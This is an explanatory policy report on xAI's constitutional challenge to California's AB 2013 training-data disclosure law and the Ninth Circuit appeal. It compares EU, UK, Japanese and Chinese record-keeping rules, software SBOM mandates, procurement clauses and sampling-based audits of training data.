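In the United States, a company can challenge a disclosure duty as unconstitutional. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It published a short description of its training data the next day. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI then asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued. The motion makes three arguments.

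The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. xAI says that its data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, and that competitors who learned its sources would acquire the ones they lacked. The company began this work in 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013, and says it had no reason to expect a law that would apply retroactively to models released since 2022. It also objects that the law gives it no way to mark anything as confidential.

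**Free speech.** The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak, even if they only have to state facts. xAI argues that AB 2013 favours some viewpoints because it exempts security, aviation and defence systems, and because legislative documents mention finding biased data. The company also argues that consumers care about a model's performance, which it already reports, so a list of datasets mainly helps competitors.

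The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages. The law also refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its development, and the second could cover far more.

The trade-secret argument is stronger for some facts than others. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it got from other people. Courts have accepted, however, that an unusual combination of public information can be a trade secret. Still, a developer would struggle to show that its use of Common Crawl gives it an advantage, because many of its competitors use it too.

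### The ruling of 4 March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction but rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The judge found a credible risk of enforcement because the state would not rule it out.

The judge found xAI's trade secret claims too general. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap and had not alleged that its own sources or cleaning methods were unusual. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, so a developer that gave specifics might do better.

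The free-speech claim depended on which test applied. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Commercial speech, which includes much product information, usually gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. A more lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers some purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

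Judge Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny because the summaries help people decide whether to use a model. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his example of a user who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. He also found that a phrase xAI had quoted about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, since further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning.

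He was less persuaded by the vagueness claim, because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint and the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of topics. He did not decide what the law means by "training" and "development".

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. California's brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), calls the summaries "classic commercial speech". The state also argues that xAI has not identified any specific secret that it would have to reveal. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect.

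Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, urges the court to use the lenient *Zauderer* test. It compares the summary to a list of ingredients and says xAI's own lawyer made the same comparison for training data when arguing that the data was secret. xAI had argued that the summaries are not commercial speech because it has no economic reason to publish them. The brief responds that tobacco companies have no economic reason to print health warnings either.

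A group of AI researchers also supported the state. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they told the court that undisclosed data can conceal illegal material, personal information and "benchmark contamination", where a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. A short summary would rarely reveal any of these, so their argument supports a more detailed record than AB 2013 requires.

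The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The lower court has paused its proceedings in the meantime, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

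### What either outcome would mean

Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, treating these reports as commercial speech. The court applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and found that it probably violated the First Amendment, partly because companies would have to rely on other firms' data or on estimates. A requirement to assess future climate risks also failed, because it called for predictions and value judgments.

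If the court applied the same reasoning to training data, it would probably accept a duty on developers to describe their own crawls and purchases. A duty to name the owner of every document, or to explain how a supplier's supplier got its data, would be more vulnerable to challenge. A right to ask whether a work is in the corpus falls in between, because the developer can search its own files but may not know who owns what it finds.

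A victory for xAI could have very different effects depending on the court's reasons. If it found the law too vague, legislators could replace the open-ended summary with a precise form like the EU's. If it objected to the loss of trade secrets, legislators could let developers withhold those, as California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced models, already does. A broad free-speech ruling would be much harder to work around. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) warns that xAI's reasoning would also call into question SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and disclosure rules in finance and health. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the case could upend such laws across the country even if xAI loses, presumably because other courts could adopt parts of the reasoning.

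A victory for California would give only limited support to stronger disclosure duties. Judge Bernal was considering a requirement to publish a short summary, and a law requiring a list of every domain or supplier would give developers far more specific secrets to defend. The appeal also concerns only temporary relief, so xAI could return with better evidence.

Requirements to disclose information confidentially may hold up better in court than requirements to publish it, even when they demand much more detail. In *Stolfi*, a 2025 case about drug prices, the Ninth Circuit considered a law under which manufacturers report to an agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. xAI says AB 2013 is different because developers must tell the public directly. That argument would do little to help xAI resist a confidential audit. The Supreme Court could still change the law,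 and a request concerning *Stolfi* was pending there in July.

A well-designed cryptographic commitment reveals no sources, so the trade-secret objection to requiring one would be weak. But consumers learn nothing from a 64-character string, so California might have to justify the requirement as a way to preserve evidence for later disputes.

### What the EU AI Office can request in private

The EU already has some of the powers that California might have to defend in court. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It must cover the training data's type, origin and size in data points, and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data. Developers that signed the documentation chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to keep each version of the documentation for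 ten years after releasing the model.

The office can request any further information it needs to check whether a developer is complying with the Act. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, a protection that xAI complains California's law lacks.

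The Act mentions access to the model but not to the training corpus, so a developer might dispute a demand to inspect the data. The office can't obtain records that the developer never made, and authors have no right to see what it receives.

The EU exempts models released under free and open-source licences from the private documentation duty unless it classes them as posing systemic risk, but their developers must still publish a summary. AB 2013 has no general exemption for models with downloadable weights. There is a good argument for exempting small volunteer projects, but people can't find out what a model was trained on just by downloading it. Regulators also have less chance to correct mistakes, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A commitment made before release is therefore especially valuable for these models.

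Developers abroad are harder to regulate. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, and a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. These rules work if the company has European customers to lose. A foreign laboratory that only posts weights online has much less reason to cooperate. Regulators could instead put duties on the European businesses that build products with those weights, but those businesses can only pass on records that the laboratory kept.

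### Britain, Japan and China

Britain's House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to make developers disclose the copyright works they had used. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 only required ministers to report on the subject. In their report, published in March 2026, ministers dropped their preference for letting developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out.

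Japan's voluntary code dates from August 2026. Under the draft the government published in December 2025, developers would follow each principle or explain why not. They would describe their training data in general terms and answer some individual questions. For example, a copyright holder preparing a lawsuit could ask whether particular web addresses were in the training data. This goes further than anything in the EU template, although a developer that refused would risk only its reputation.

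China has the most detailed rules on record-keeping. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must use lawfully obtained data and explain its sources, scale and types to regulators during inspections. Under a 2024 technical standard, which China has since developed into a national standard, companies should keep collection records for crawled data, contracts for purchased data and licences for open datasets. They should not collect pages whose owners have refused, for instance through robots.txt, and should reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

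On paper, China's rules come close to combining internal records with access for inspectors. But companies must screen out political material that the Chinese government suppresses, so records that could help an author also help a censor. The rules don't require companies to publish the records and don't cover models unavailable to the public in China. Democratic governments could require the same records without the political screening, but they would need to limit how inspectors may use them.

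### What happened to software mandates

US experience with software security suggests that a duty lasts longer when it is based in legislation and someone has the power to refuse a product. After the SolarWinds attack, President Biden issued an executive order in May 2021 on the security of software sold to the federal government. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect a signed statement from each supplier that it followed secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM).

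CISA did not publish the standard form for suppliers' security statements until March 2024, and most suppliers vouched for themselves. In January 2025, President Biden ordered changes that would have made suppliers submit supporting evidence for CISA to check. President Trump cancelled them that June. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement, arguing that it had put paperwork ahead of security. Agencies may still ask for the statements and for software bills of materials (SBOMs).

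A separate requirement for medical devices has been more durable. A law Congress passed in 2022 requires makers of internet-connected devices to include an SBOM when they apply for approval. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse an application without one, so manufacturers have a strong reason to supply it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also controls access to a market. From December 2027, manufacturers selling most kinds of software and connected hardware in the EU will have to draw up a machine-readable SBOM. They needn't publish it, but authorities can request it. The SBOM must cover at least the "top-level" components, those the manufacturer included directly. A similar minimum for training data would be too weak, because a developer could list Common Crawl without listing the websites its data came from.

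The budget office's complaint about paperwork could also apply to provenance records, because a developer can fill in every field of a form with statements that nobody tests. Regulators can reduce this risk by asking for files that software can check, such as hashes and saved robots.txt rules, and by testing a sample. The American statements were easy to sign partly because agencies rarely had the evidence to contradict them.

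### Purchasing rules and outside auditors

Governments can also demand records as customers. Under guidance from December 2025, US agencies are already supposed to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as model or data cards (short descriptions of a model or dataset). An agency could add a contract clause requiring document-level records and access for an auditor. The clause would bind foreign developers that want the contract, and a supplier that agreed to it would have a weaker constitutional objection than one subject to a general law. Banks and hospitals could use the same clause, since they may worry about legal liability for the AI products they buy.

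Purchasing rules don't affect developers that don't want the contract, and a new administration can withdraw them quickly, as happened with the software requirement. They work best where the buyer is large and can realistically choose another supplier.

A voluntary agreement may bring in outside auditors sooner. Six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that they have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The companies will also be hiring their own auditors, an arrangement that has caused conflicts of interest in financial auditing.

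If the standards cover training data, an auditor could start by picking 300 passages at random from the files that the training run read and asking the developer to trace each one to a crawl record, contract or receipt. If the developer could trace all 300, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passages in those files were untraceable. The auditor would have to take the sample from the training cluster's storage, because a developer that had added pirated novels would be unlikely to include them in a copy prepared for the audit.
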